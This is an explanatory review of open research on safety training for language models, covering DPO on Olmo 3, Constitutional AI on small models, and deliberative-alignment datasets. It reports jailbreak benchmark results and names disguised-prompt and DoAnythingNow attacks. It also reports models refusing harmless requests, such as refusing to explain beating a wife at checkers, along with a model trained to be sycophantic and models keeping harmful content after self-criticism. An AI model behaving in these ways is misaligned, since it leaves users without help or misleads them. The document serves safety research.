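Supervised fine-tuning improved safety by far the most, and DPO then raised the rate of unsafe answers in both branches on every measure. In the Instruct branch, there were ten more unsafe answers out of 436 on SORRY-Bench, which could be chance. On AILuminate, there were about 50 more out of 1,200 in each branch, which chance is unlikely to explain. The two judges' counts of unsafe answers differ widely, but both rose after DPO.

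Reinforcement learning lowered the rate of unsafe answers in the Think branch on both benchmarks. In the Instruct branch, it lowered the rate on SORRY-Bench but raised it slightly on AILuminate. The remaining five versions, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3%, for a version trained to follow precise instructions, to 55.7%, well above the base model's rate, for one trained on general conversation. The effect of reinforcement learning on safety therefore depends heavily on what it rewards.

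The Think branch gave more unsafe answers than the Instruct branch at every stage, but the Cognizant researchers point out that their comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The Think model went through 45 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, compared with 3.4 billion for Instruct, and its preference pairs and later rewards were also different. The drop from the base model may come partly from the prompt format, because the researchers gave the base model the bare text of each request but put requests to the other versions in a chat format.

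### Fewer refusals of every kind

Ettinger and colleagues also tested their models after each stage, using many of the same benchmarks as Tülu 3. Tülu 3's score on WildJailbreakTest combines harmful and harmless prompts, but for Olmo 3 there is a separate score for each. Higher is better in every row of this table, which covers the Instruct models:

| Test | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B final | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B final |
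|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful prompts refused (WildJailbreakTest) | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
| Disguised harmless prompts answered (WildJailbreakTest) | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| DoAnythingNow prompts refused | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 | 93.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Safe answers on HarmBench | 87.7 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the 32B model refused about 13% of the harmless prompts. DPO almost eliminated this over-refusal, but the model then failed to refuse about 49% of disguised harmful prompts, up from about 17%. It had become more willing to answer disguised prompts, whether harmful or harmless. Someone who cares mostly about over-refusal could reasonably call this stage an improvement.

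HarmBench is an exception to the pattern, because scores rose during DPO in Olmo 3 but fell in Tülu 3. The difference may come from the scoring, since Lambert and colleagues counted refusals for Tülu 3, while Ettinger and colleagues counted safe answers for Olmo 3. A model that replaces refusals with harmless replies scores lower by the first method but not by the second.

For the 7B Think model, the developers' results conflict with Cognizant's. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO slightly increased refusals of disguised harmful prompts, from 23.4% to 27.5%, and raised the HarmBench score from 67.8 to 72.7. The two groups used different prompts, judges and sampling settings, and it is unclear from the published results which difference explains the conflict. It is therefore uncertain whether DPO lowered safety in the Think models, though the claim is well supported for the Instruct models.

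Further reinforcement learning can also greatly change a model's safety. Ettinger and colleagues extended this stage for the 32B Think model and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its refusal rate on disguised harmful prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, while the share of disguised harmless prompts it answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%.

### Predicting the change from the data

If the preference pairs caused the loss of refusals, evidence of this should be present in the pairs before any training. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, looked for such evidence with the 7B Instruct model. They first measured the values the model expressed at each training stage. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO.

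They then predicted the changes during DPO from the dataset alone. A model's internal activity while it processes text is a long list of numbers, and researchers can find a direction in the space of such lists that corresponds to a value such as caution. For each pair, Sun and colleagues subtracted the activity for the rejected answer from the activity for the chosen one, then calculated the dot product of this difference with the direction for each value. In an example with only two numbers, suppose the average difference is (−2, 1) and the direction for caution is (0.8, 0.6). The dot product is −1.6 + 0.6 = −1, so training on these pairs should make the model less cautious.

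The predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the measured changes, where 1 would mean that the predicted order was exactly right. But Sun and colleagues found that most of the change in values came from the model refusing less often. They think their method was probably detecting this lower tendency to refuse. So the study is better evidence that the pairs discouraged refusal than that they gave the model new values.

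The way Ettinger and colleagues built the pairs may explain this. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 259,786 pairs in the Instruct dataset. In 124,942 of them, the chosen answer comes from a strong model and the rejected answer from a weak one, whatever the request. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 rated four answers using the UltraFeedback instructions, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers became the pair. Two of the four always came from smaller or older models, to increase the contrast.

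More capable models are not necessarily more cautious. The models that wrote answers for GPT-4.1 to rate included Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, which refused only 25.7% and 17.4% of the disguised harmful prompts in the developers' tests. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct refused 83.5% of them after supervised fine-tuning. If models like Qwen and Gemma wrote many of the chosen answers, some of Olmo's lost safety may be due to behaviour transferred from them. Nobody has tested this by having more cautious models write the chosen answers.

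### Tracing the loss to particular pairs

Comparing released versions of a model cannot show why safety fell, because the developers changed both the data and the training method between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The preference pairs may have rewarded compliance, DPO may weaken refusals regardless of the data, or the model may have forgotten some of its safety training while it learned other things. Distinguishing these explanations requires new training runs that change one thing at a time.

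Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, carried out such runs at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Olmo 3 data and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into recognizable features. For each group of related features, they compared how often it appeared in chosen and in rejected answers. The differences closely predicted which features would become more or less common in the model's answers after DPO ($R^2 = 0.9$, where 1 is a perfect fit). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$).

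The comparison also revealed pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one did not. The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) describes requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the loss of safety to pairs like these. It also found patterns that few people would think to test for, such as a group of pairs that rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

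Llama models also lost refusals. Bhalla and colleagues studied two Llama 3.1 models and two Olmo 3 models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. After DPO on this data, all four complied with harmful requests more often and refused fewer harmless ones. The recipe transferred in the sense used for the safety-tuned LLaMAs, but here it carried a side effect over to another developer's base models.

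Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent the loss. The simplest method, data filtering, removes or gives less weight to pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests. A second method, reward shaping, keeps the pairs but adjusts each answer's reward by subtracting a score for how strongly the answer expresses an unwanted trait, multiplied by a chosen strength $\lambda$.

In DPO, this means adding $\lambda$ times the difference between the two answers' trait scores to the margin inside the loss. Take a pair whose chosen answer complies with a harmful request. At the start of ordinary training, the margin is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the pair's influence on the weights is proportional to 0.5. If the trait score adds 2 to the margin, the loss is only 0.127 and the influence drops to 0.12, because the score already accounts for most of the preference. With a larger $\lambda$, the model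 can even become more inclined to refuse than it was before DPO, which filtering cannot achieve because it only removes training pairs.

Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests in all four models without a matching increase in refusals of harmless ones. The models also kept much of the general improvement from DPO. Steering the models' internal activity during training worked less well. Adding a prompt that explains the unwanted behaviour gave no consistent benefit, so the researchers dropped that method.

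These runs show that DPO does not have to weaken refusals, since the same pairs produced a safer model with a different reward. They are weaker evidence about what caused the original decline in refusals, because reward shaping can push a model towards refusal and so offset a loss from any cause. Filtering out the harmful pairs tests the cause more directly, and Ai2 claims only that those pairs explain part of the decline. Forgetting could explain some of the rest, as could the many ordinary pairs in which the more forthcoming answer was preferred.

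## Constitutional AI repeated on small open models

The criteria that GPT-4o used to rate answers for Tülu 3 left out harmlessness. In Constitutional AI, a developer writes such criteria as a short list of principles (the "constitution"). A model uses them first to criticize and rewrite its own answers, and later to choose the better of two answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), and their main results came from a closed model with 52 billion parameters.

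The method appeals to groups with little money because it replaces tens of thousands of human judgements about harm with about a page of principles. However, the model writes much of its own training text, and a small model may write it badly. In 2025 an attempt with Llama 3 8B produced a model that repeated itself endlessly, and later work such as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites this failure as a general risk for smaller models. But the experiment does not establish that the model's size caused the failure, and other models of about the same size have undergone similar training without it.

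### How the method works

Bai and colleagues started with a model they had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. In the first phase, this model answered a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour. It then criticized its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrote the answer to address the criticism. The researchers repeated the criticism and rewriting four times per prompt, drawing a new principle each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and the rewritten answers, leaving out the criticisms.

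In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model receives both answers, labelled A and B, along with a randomly chosen principle, and its probabilities for "A" and "B" show how strongly it prefers one answer over the other. These preferences are used to train a reward model, which then provides the reward for the usual reinforcement learning.

In an invented example, a user asks for a note telling a neighbour that his piano playing is awful. The model's first answer compares the music to a cat falling downstairs. Prompted with a principle against unkindness, the model criticises the note because it mocks the neighbour and will probably start a quarrel. The rewrite mentions the thin walls and asks the neighbour to play before nine in the evening. Fine-tuning on the request and this rewrite makes the model more likely to write polite notes.

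The fine-tuned model now answers the request twice. Answer A is another polite note, and answer B refuses to write anything critical of a neighbour. Under the principle, the better answer is the one a wise and friendly person would give. Suppose the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.8 and 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model matches this label when it scores A higher than B by $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If the label were "A is better", training would keep widening the gap. Bai and colleagues got much better results with graded labels than with all-or-nothing ones.

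The researchers used the feedback model only for harmlessness, where it produced 182,831 comparisons. For helpfulness, they used 135,296 comparisons made by people. They also mixed ordinary helpful answers into the first phase. Human testers found the final models less harmful than models trained on people's judgements of harm. The final models almost always explained their objections instead of giving a stock refusal.

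### The replication on Llama 3 8B

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) applied Constitutional AI to Meta's Llama 3 8B. Zhang first taught the base model to follow instructions with Alpaca-GPT4, a public set of instructions and answers. The model then answered harmful questions from Anthropic, criticized its answers and rewrote them, which produced 10,000 training examples. In the second phase, GPT-4o chose between pairs of answers, and Zhang trained the model on 5,000 pairs with DPO instead of using a reward model and reinforcement learning.

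The table compares the final model with the instruction-tuned one. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and a judge model scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on HEx-PHI | 71% | 42% | −40.8% |
| MT-Bench, first answer | 6.84 | 6.63 | −3.2% |
| MT-Bench, second answer | 5.28 | 4.28 | −18.9% |
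| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 | −9.8% |

Zhang suggests that helpfulness fell because the model declined some toxic questions. Such refusals are unlikely to explain much of the loss, since MT-Bench covers subjects such as writing, maths and coding. Most of the loss came on the second answer. Each training example paired a question with a single answer, so the model may have become worse at follow-up questions.

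Some of the final model's answers also failed to stop. In these answers, the model offered further help, thanked the user for using the chatbot, wished them a great day with a smiley, and then repeated these lines with small changes. Zhang calls this "model collapse", a term for the decline of models trained on their own output, but gives no figure for how often it happened.

Zhang traced the loops to the first phase, where many rewrites contained strings of repeated emojis. In Zhang's explanation, an 8-billion-parameter model cannot separate such noise from meaningful text, while a 52-billion-parameter model can. Zhang concluded that the ability to self-improve emerges only in larger models.

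### Other possible causes of the collapse

Size was only one of many differences between the two experiments:

| | Bai and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the rewrites | Up to 52B, trained on human judgements of helpfulness | 8B, fine-tuned on Alpaca-GPT4 |
| Sample criticisms and rewrites in the prompt | Yes | None mentioned |
| First-phase harmful prompts | 182,831, with four rewrites each | 10,000, with one rewrite each |
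| Ordinary helpful data | In both phases | None mentioned after instruction tuning |
| Judge | Pretrained language model, graded labels | GPT-4o, all-or-nothing labels |
| Second-phase training | Reward model and reinforcement learning | DPO |

Several of these could have contributed to the loops. The later training included no ordinary data, so it gave the model no examples of how a normal answer ends. Bai and colleagues added sample criticisms because even their model sometimes wrote a criticism where a rewrite belonged. The judge, GPT-4o, was far more capable than Llama 3 8B, so poor judgement by the small model cannot explain the problems in the second phase. GPT-4o may have favoured answers with polite endings, in which case DPO would have reinforced those endings, but Zhang did not test this.

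Large models can also pick up stock phrases. Bai and colleagues found that too much reinforcement learning led their models to tell users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most harmful prompts. This is much milder than an endless loop, but both are habits that training amplified.

The best evidence against the size explanation is an earlier experiment, Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), in which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote usable training text. Mistral 7B Instruct, guided by sample conversations, wrote the criticisms and rewrites, and the researchers fine-tuned the Mistral 7B base model on the results together with UltraChat, a large set of ordinary conversations. Adding some of the rewrites raised the MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38. Hugging Face attributes the increase to the quality of Mistral 7B Instruct, which had more training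 than the base model. DPO made the scores more variable but did not clearly lower them. On ten harmful prompts, the final model gave ten safe answers, compared with five for a model trained without the constitutional data, though ten prompts is a very small sample.

The loss of helpfulness and the endless loops may have separate causes. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a small project that used a newer Mistral 7B Instruct, mixed ordinary data into the training data. It reports no loops, but the model's MT-Bench score still fell from 6.62 to 6.01, about the same relative drop as Zhang's.

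The same project points to a flaw in the method that has little to do with model size. Because principles were drawn at random, a response giving advice on shoplifting could be revised under a principle about misogyny. The model then removed any hint of gender bias but left the advice in place, and this rewrite would go into the training set. By the project's count, six of Anthropic's 16 principles mention illegality. A single draw misses all six 62.5% of the time, while four independent draws miss them about 15% of the time ($0.625^4 = 0.153$). Zhang's single round therefore gave bad rewrites fewer chances of correction than four would. Choosing principles by context did not solve the problem in this project, perhaps because the first version discarded about 60% of the prompts.

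The amount of preference data could also matter, though too little seems to produce a weak effect rather than a collapse. The blog post *Constitutional AI from Base Models* describes training Llama 3.2 3B on just 42 preference pairs. The attack success rate barely fell, from 88.8% to 87.9%, and helpfulness stayed the same.

Zhang later tried to fix the collapse in a course report, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to remove emojis, repeated sentences and cut-off endings from the rewrites and the answer pairs, without changing which answers were refusals. Training then ran smoothly, and the share of pairs in which the model favoured the chosen answer rose from 32% to 68%. However, Zhang did not measure the new model's repetition, helpfulness or attack success rate, or train a comparison model on uncleaned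 data. The training curves are weak evidence because, as Zhang notes, they match the healthy part of the curves from the run that collapsed. If tests show that the model no longer gets stuck repeating itself, the problem was mostly untidy text, since the cleaning did not change the small model's judgements about harm.

### Recognizing harm and criticizing it

Tidy text can still contain poor criticism. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) tested this directly by having four models answer 90 harmful prompts from HarmBench, criticize their answers and rewrite them. One was R1-Llama, a Llama 3.1 8B base model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The researchers first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse, so that any improvement would come from the self-criticism. They did not train any model on the rewrites.

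They show the harm rates in a chart, and the last column here summarizes their description. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and in the morality test the model judges whether an action is wrong.

| Model | SafetyBench, average of seven categories | Morality test, before and after suppression | Improvement from self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama 8B | 73.6 | 56.8 → 56.2 | Strongest, with no harmful answers left in several categories |
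| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8 | 60.2 → 59.4 | Strong |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.7 | 73.7 → 71.8 | Limited |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.1 | 73.7 → 53.7 | Limited |

The SafetyBench scores are from after the suppression. R1-Llama has the lowest average but improved its answers the most, so a good score on this test did not guarantee good criticism. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to pick the right option from a list, while criticizing an answer requires it to find the problem in a longer text, describe it and correct it. The format made a large difference for Qwen, which after the suppression almost always replied "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong but could still classify harmful situations correctly from a list of options.

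The models also failed in different ways. Gemma and Qwen often missed the harm, and some criticisms even suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often noticed the harm but kept the content and added a warning. Suppressing refusals might explain these differences, since it damaged Qwen and Gemma more than the two Llama models. An unaltered Qwen might criticize its answers much better. Size does not explain the differences, because Gemma was the largest of the four.

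Small models may find some kinds of fault harder to detect than others. *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*, a blog post, describes a Qwen3 8B model trained to be sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users. On 25 factual prompts, self-criticism cut sycophancy by 44%. On 25 requests for feedback, where there was no fact to check, it improved no answers and made two worse. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the critic, fine-tuning on the rewrites lowered the sycophancy score from 0.447 to 0.348, while DPO on the same rewrites, paired with the original answers, lowered it to 0.166. This suggests that the training method mattered as well as the quality of the rewrites, although the rewrites were about 10% longer than the originals and the judge may have rewarded length.

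### Later training on self-written text

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues adapted Constitutional AI to give Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B new personalities. A larger model, with the constitution in its prompt, wrote the chosen answers for DPO. Each small model then wrote 12,000 transcripts in which it described itself or talked to itself, and was trained on them. Scores on common benchmarks did not drop. The researchers saw some collapse, but including the conversations reduced it because they were much more varied than the self-descriptions. They also added two terms to the DPO loss, one to limit drift and one to keep the chosen answers probable. Zhang mentions neither safeguard. The recipe transferred well between models, raising the average correlation between their rankings of character traits from 0.44 to 0.87.

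Work from 2026 often uses a stronger model at some stage. For *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a 405-billion-parameter model criticized and rewrote responses, and Mistral 7B trained on 1,000 of the resulting examples, half of them ordinary helpful ones. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b wrote its own answers while reasoning about the constitution, a step borrowed from deliberative alignment. The researchers kept only the answers and reasoning that followed the constitution, mixed in maths and coding problems, and used a Claude model as the judge for reinforcement learning. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a recipe that instead uses the same model as the teacher, with the constitution in its prompt, and trains an adapter to reproduce the teacher's behaviour without the prompt.

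Small models can also learn to judge safety. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with an outside judge scored 98.2% on a safety measure when it chose among its own answers, and 99.4% when a 120-billion-parameter judge chose. Saha, Halder and colleagues found in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) that models with 1 to 2 billion parameters became safer, without becoming less helpful, when trained on preferences among their own answers, though outside models scored those answers. None of these studies reran Zhang's procedure on a larger Llama with everything else unchanged, which would most directly test whether size caused the loops.

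## Deliberative alignment rebuilt with open reasoning models

Constitutional AI uses written principles to shape the training data, but doesn't train the model on the text of the principles. OpenAI argued in December 2024 that such a model has to infer the rules from examples, which takes a lot of data, and that it then handles unfamiliar cases poorly. OpenAI's alternative, deliberative alignment, trains a model on reasoning that refers to the rules. OpenAI used it for o1 and its other reasoning models, which write out their reasoning (the "trace") before they answer.

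Researchers outside OpenAI could try something similar to deliberative alignment once the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Two open datasets from that year, SafeChain and STAR-1, made R1-style models safer through supervised fine-tuning alone. STAR-1 improved safety much more, but it also made models refuse more harmless requests, whereas OpenAI had reported fewer such refusals with its method.

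### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show this model a prompt together with the relevant safety policies, and record its reasoning and answer. A reward model that can also read the policies filters out poor records.
3. Delete the policies from the records, and fine-tune the model on the prompts, traces and answers that remain.
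4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the same reward model scores new answers against the policies.

Deleting the rules from the prompt in the third step puts them into the weights. A trace might say that the rules forbid helping someone hide from the police. Fine-tuning makes that sentence more probable even though the prompt no longer contains the rule, so the model has to learn the rule. Afterwards, nobody needs to include a long policy document with every request.

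OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks, in a simple cipher, how to take payments that the police cannot trace. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the question, notes that the user wants to avoid the police, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing and decides to refuse.

OpenAI reports that o1 complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o and other leading models. This comparison cannot isolate the method's effect, because o1 differs from those models in many other ways. In the full paper, *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) also tested the stages separately. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning gives the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refines its safety reasoning.

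### What outsiders had to supply

OpenAI did not release o1's weights, the training data or a set of policies that others could reuse, and it hides o1's full reasoning traces from users. Anyone repeating the work needed their own policies, prompts, judge and source of traces. DeepSeek's R1 provided the traces because it shows its reasoning. DeepSeek also fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs and released them as smaller R1 models.

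These smaller models needed safety training. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFECHAIN* that the 7-billion-parameter version gave safe responses to only 36.4% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. A judge model also rated Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as safer than the R1 model derived from it, which suggests that the reasoning training weakened existing safeguards.

The models could still refuse, however. When the researchers made the 7B model skip its reasoning, 99.7% of its responses to the same requests were safe. Skipping the reasoning is a poor remedy because people choose the model for its reasoning, so the researchers looked for training data that would improve safety and leave the reasoning intact.

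### SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, the dataset also used for Tülu 3, with equal numbers of plain and disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless. The teacher, the 70-billion-parameter R1 model, wrote five responses to each prompt without being shown any safety policies. Llama Guard, a judge model from Meta, checked the responses, and the researchers kept a prompt only if all five were safe. They then picked one of the five at random, which left about 40,000 examples.

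The filter favours easy prompts. If the teacher responds safely to a prompt 99% of the time, the prompt has a 95% chance of passing ($0.99^5$). At 70%, the chance is 17%. The students' training data therefore contained few of the requests that their teacher handled badly.

For comparison, the researchers also trained each model on the same prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, which contain no reasoning. The table shows the percentage of safe responses on two sets of harmful prompts, and accuracy on a maths test and a coding test:

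| Model and training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 7B | 36.4 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 39.3 |
| with SafeChain | 53.4 | 61.2 | 83.6 | 39.6 |
| with GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 14.5 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 46.6 | 48.8 | 86.6 | 40.4 |
| with SafeChain | 62.3 | 62.8 | 83.2 | 40.5 |
| with GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1 | 97.2 | 70.0 | 17.4 |

SafeChain raised safety by 12 to 17 points with little loss of reasoning ability. The GPT-3.5 answers made both models much safer but drastically worse at coding, probably because the models learned to answer without reasoning first.

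The students ended up about as safe as their teacher, which scored 55.3% on StrongREJECT and 67.2% on WildJailbreak. Filtering removed the teacher's unsafe responses but could not improve on the teacher's judgement.

### STAR-1

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) followed OpenAI's description more closely. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They wrote policies for eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy states an objective and explains how to respond to different kinds of request.

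GPT-4o assigned each instruction to one or more categories. The full R1 model, with 671 billion parameters, then received the instruction and the matching policy and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results on safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The researchers then removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 were left.

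Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on them took 45 minutes on eight workstation graphics cards. The safety score is the average percentage of safe responses on four test sets, and the reasoning score averages five tests of maths, coding and knowledge. The last column shows the ordinary assistant of the same family and size:

| R1 model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Safety of ordinary assistant |
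|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 85.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 86.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 88.0 |

Safety scores rose by 40 points on average, and reasoning scores fell by 1.1. The recipe worked across two model families and five sizes, with smaller gains on the larger models because they were safer to begin with.

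Wang, Tu and colleagues also trained the Qwen 7B model on SafeChain. All 40,000 examples brought its safety score to 70.6, and a random 1,000 brought it to 67.1, so the extra 39,000 added little. The team credits STAR-1's advantage to its policies and strict filtering. The filtering clearly helped, since 1,000 lower-scoring STAR-1 examples gave only 83.9. The case for the policies is weaker because the two datasets also had different teacher models. STAR-1's teacher, the full R1, was 84.7% safe on StrongREJECT in Jiang and colleagues' tests, far ahead of the 70B model that wrote SafeChain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also cites a study in which simple reasoning made models about as safe as more elaborate reasoning did.

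For reasoning models, removing the traces and training only on the answers lowered the final safety score from 90.3 to 54.1 for the 1.5B model and from 94.6 to 89.5 for the 8B. Ordinary assistants showed the opposite pattern. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 91.4 with the traces and 97.7 without them. The recipe therefore transfers between reasoning models of different families, but a developer working with an ordinary assistant would do better to leave out the traces.

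### Over-refusal and a retest on Qwen3

All 1,000 STAR-1 prompts are harmful, and the trained models began to refuse harmless prompts too. On XSTest, two of the models answered an average of 68.9% of the harmless prompts. Adding up to 915 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data raised that average to 78.1% but lowered the safety score from 94.0 to 90.3.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, tried both datasets on Qwen3, a newer family. Each figure is an average over five test sets:

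| Training | Qwen3 4B: safe | Qwen3 4B: over-refusal | Qwen3 8B: safe | Qwen3 8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 6.0% | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| SafeChain | 65.8% | 8.2% | 71.8% | 5.3% |
| STAR-1 | 90.2% | 22.0% | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| STAR-1 with harmless examples | 83.1% | 18.2% | 84.7% | 15.2% |

STAR-1 worked again, with the same side effect. SafeChain hardly changed the average, but on the 4B model it raised safety on WildJailbreak from 27.4% to 40.6% and lowered it on StrongREJECT from 96.5% to 69.3%. Qwen3 already handled plain harmful requests better than SafeChain's teacher did, so imitating that teacher probably made Qwen3 worse at handling them.

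A model can misapply a safety rule and refuse a harmless request. When asked how to beat one's wife at checkers, a model trained on STAR-1 with the harmless examples recalled the harassment policy, reasoned that winning might demean her, and refused. It had learned to look for a matching rule but not to check whether the rule applied.

Adding a one-sentence safety reminder to the prompt, without any training, worked about as well as training on STAR-1 with the harmless examples. It gave Qwen3 8B a safety score of 84.2% and an over-refusal rate of 12.7%. But users of an open-weight model can delete a reminder more easily than they can remove trained behavior.

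### Which teacher makes a student safe

SafeChain and STAR-1 each used a single teacher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) compared seven teachers with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters: six of the smaller R1 models and Alibaba's QwQ 32B. It paired each teacher with six ordinary assistants as students, the largest being Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct.

They reused the STAR-1 prompts from before the set was cut to 1,000, along with policies for the same eight categories. The policy on violence, for example, forbids help with planning an attack but allows an explanation of historical battles. They told the teachers to treat the policies as their own memory, so that the traces would still make sense after the policies were removed. They used Llama Guard to filter out unsafe examples, then trained the students on the rest with adapters.

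Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer. The differences in safety between students persisted after reinforcement learning. Some teachers worked poorly even with a student from their own model family, so neither size nor a shared family was a reliable basis for choosing a teacher.

Teacher size had a clearer effect on general ability. When Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct learned from the 1.5B teacher, it lost between 48% and 57% of its utility, measured with school maths and general knowledge questions. STAR-1's models lost about a point, but they were already reasoning models, and their teacher was far more capable. Distillation evidently passes on a teacher's weaknesses along with its caution, and can pass on other unintended traits.

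### Traces of the original model in unsafe answers

Pathmanathan and Huang also had each student answer every harmful prompt eight times. On many of the prompts a student had failed, more than half of its eight answers were safe. The students had learned to refuse these requests but did so unreliably.

The researchers suspected that the unsafe answers came from habits that the students had before this training. If so, the trained student should process its unsafe answers much as the original student would. They found two signs of this. The two versions' predictions for the next token differed less on unsafe answers than on safe ones. Their internal activity at the last token of the answer was also more alike, as measured by cosine similarity:

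$$
\text{similarity} = \frac{h_{\text{trained}}\cdot h_{\text{original}}}{\lVert h_{\text{trained}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{original}}\rVert}
$$

Here $h$ is a model's activation vector at one layer. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Their remedy is to generate eight answers and keep the one whose activity is least similar between the trained model and the original. Suppose the activity for one answer is (4, 3) in the trained model and (3, 4) in the original, a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. If the activity for another answer is (0, 5) in the trained model and (4, 3) in the original, the similarity is 15/25, or 0.6, so the method keeps the second answer over the first.

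This cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% across all teacher-student pairs, depending on the test. These are relative reductions, so a 28% cut would lower a rate of 40% to about 29%. After reinforcement learning, the cuts ranged from 22% to 48%. Selecting the answers in which the model was most confident instead made safety worse.

The evidence fits the idea of lingering habits, but another explanation is possible. The students learned almost only to write careful refusals, so any answer without that style would resemble the original model's answers, whether or not an old habit caused it. The selection method might also favour refusing harmless requests, but the researchers did not measure this. Scores fell by 7.6% in maths and 11.4% in general knowledge, a loss of general ability that the researchers call minimal. The method also needs eight answers and a second model for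 each request.

### Restoring safety with thirty prompts

In the restoration experiments in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the researchers trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5-3B, using scores instead of having it imitate a teacher's traces. During training, the prompt included instructions to assess each request and refuse harmful ones. The researchers removed these instructions for the final test. Deliberative alignment similarly includes guidance when the model produces its training answers and omits it when people use the model.

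Claude Opus 4.8 graded answers to 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. For a harmful prompt, the answer counted for 75% of the reward and the reasoning trace for 25%. If the trace contained some of the harmful content but the answer was a full refusal, the total might be 0.875, with 0.75 from the answer and 0.125 from the trace.

The training method, evolution strategies, makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores them all, and moves the model towards the changes that did well:

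$$
w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha\big[\,g - \lambda\,(w - w_0)\,\big]
$$

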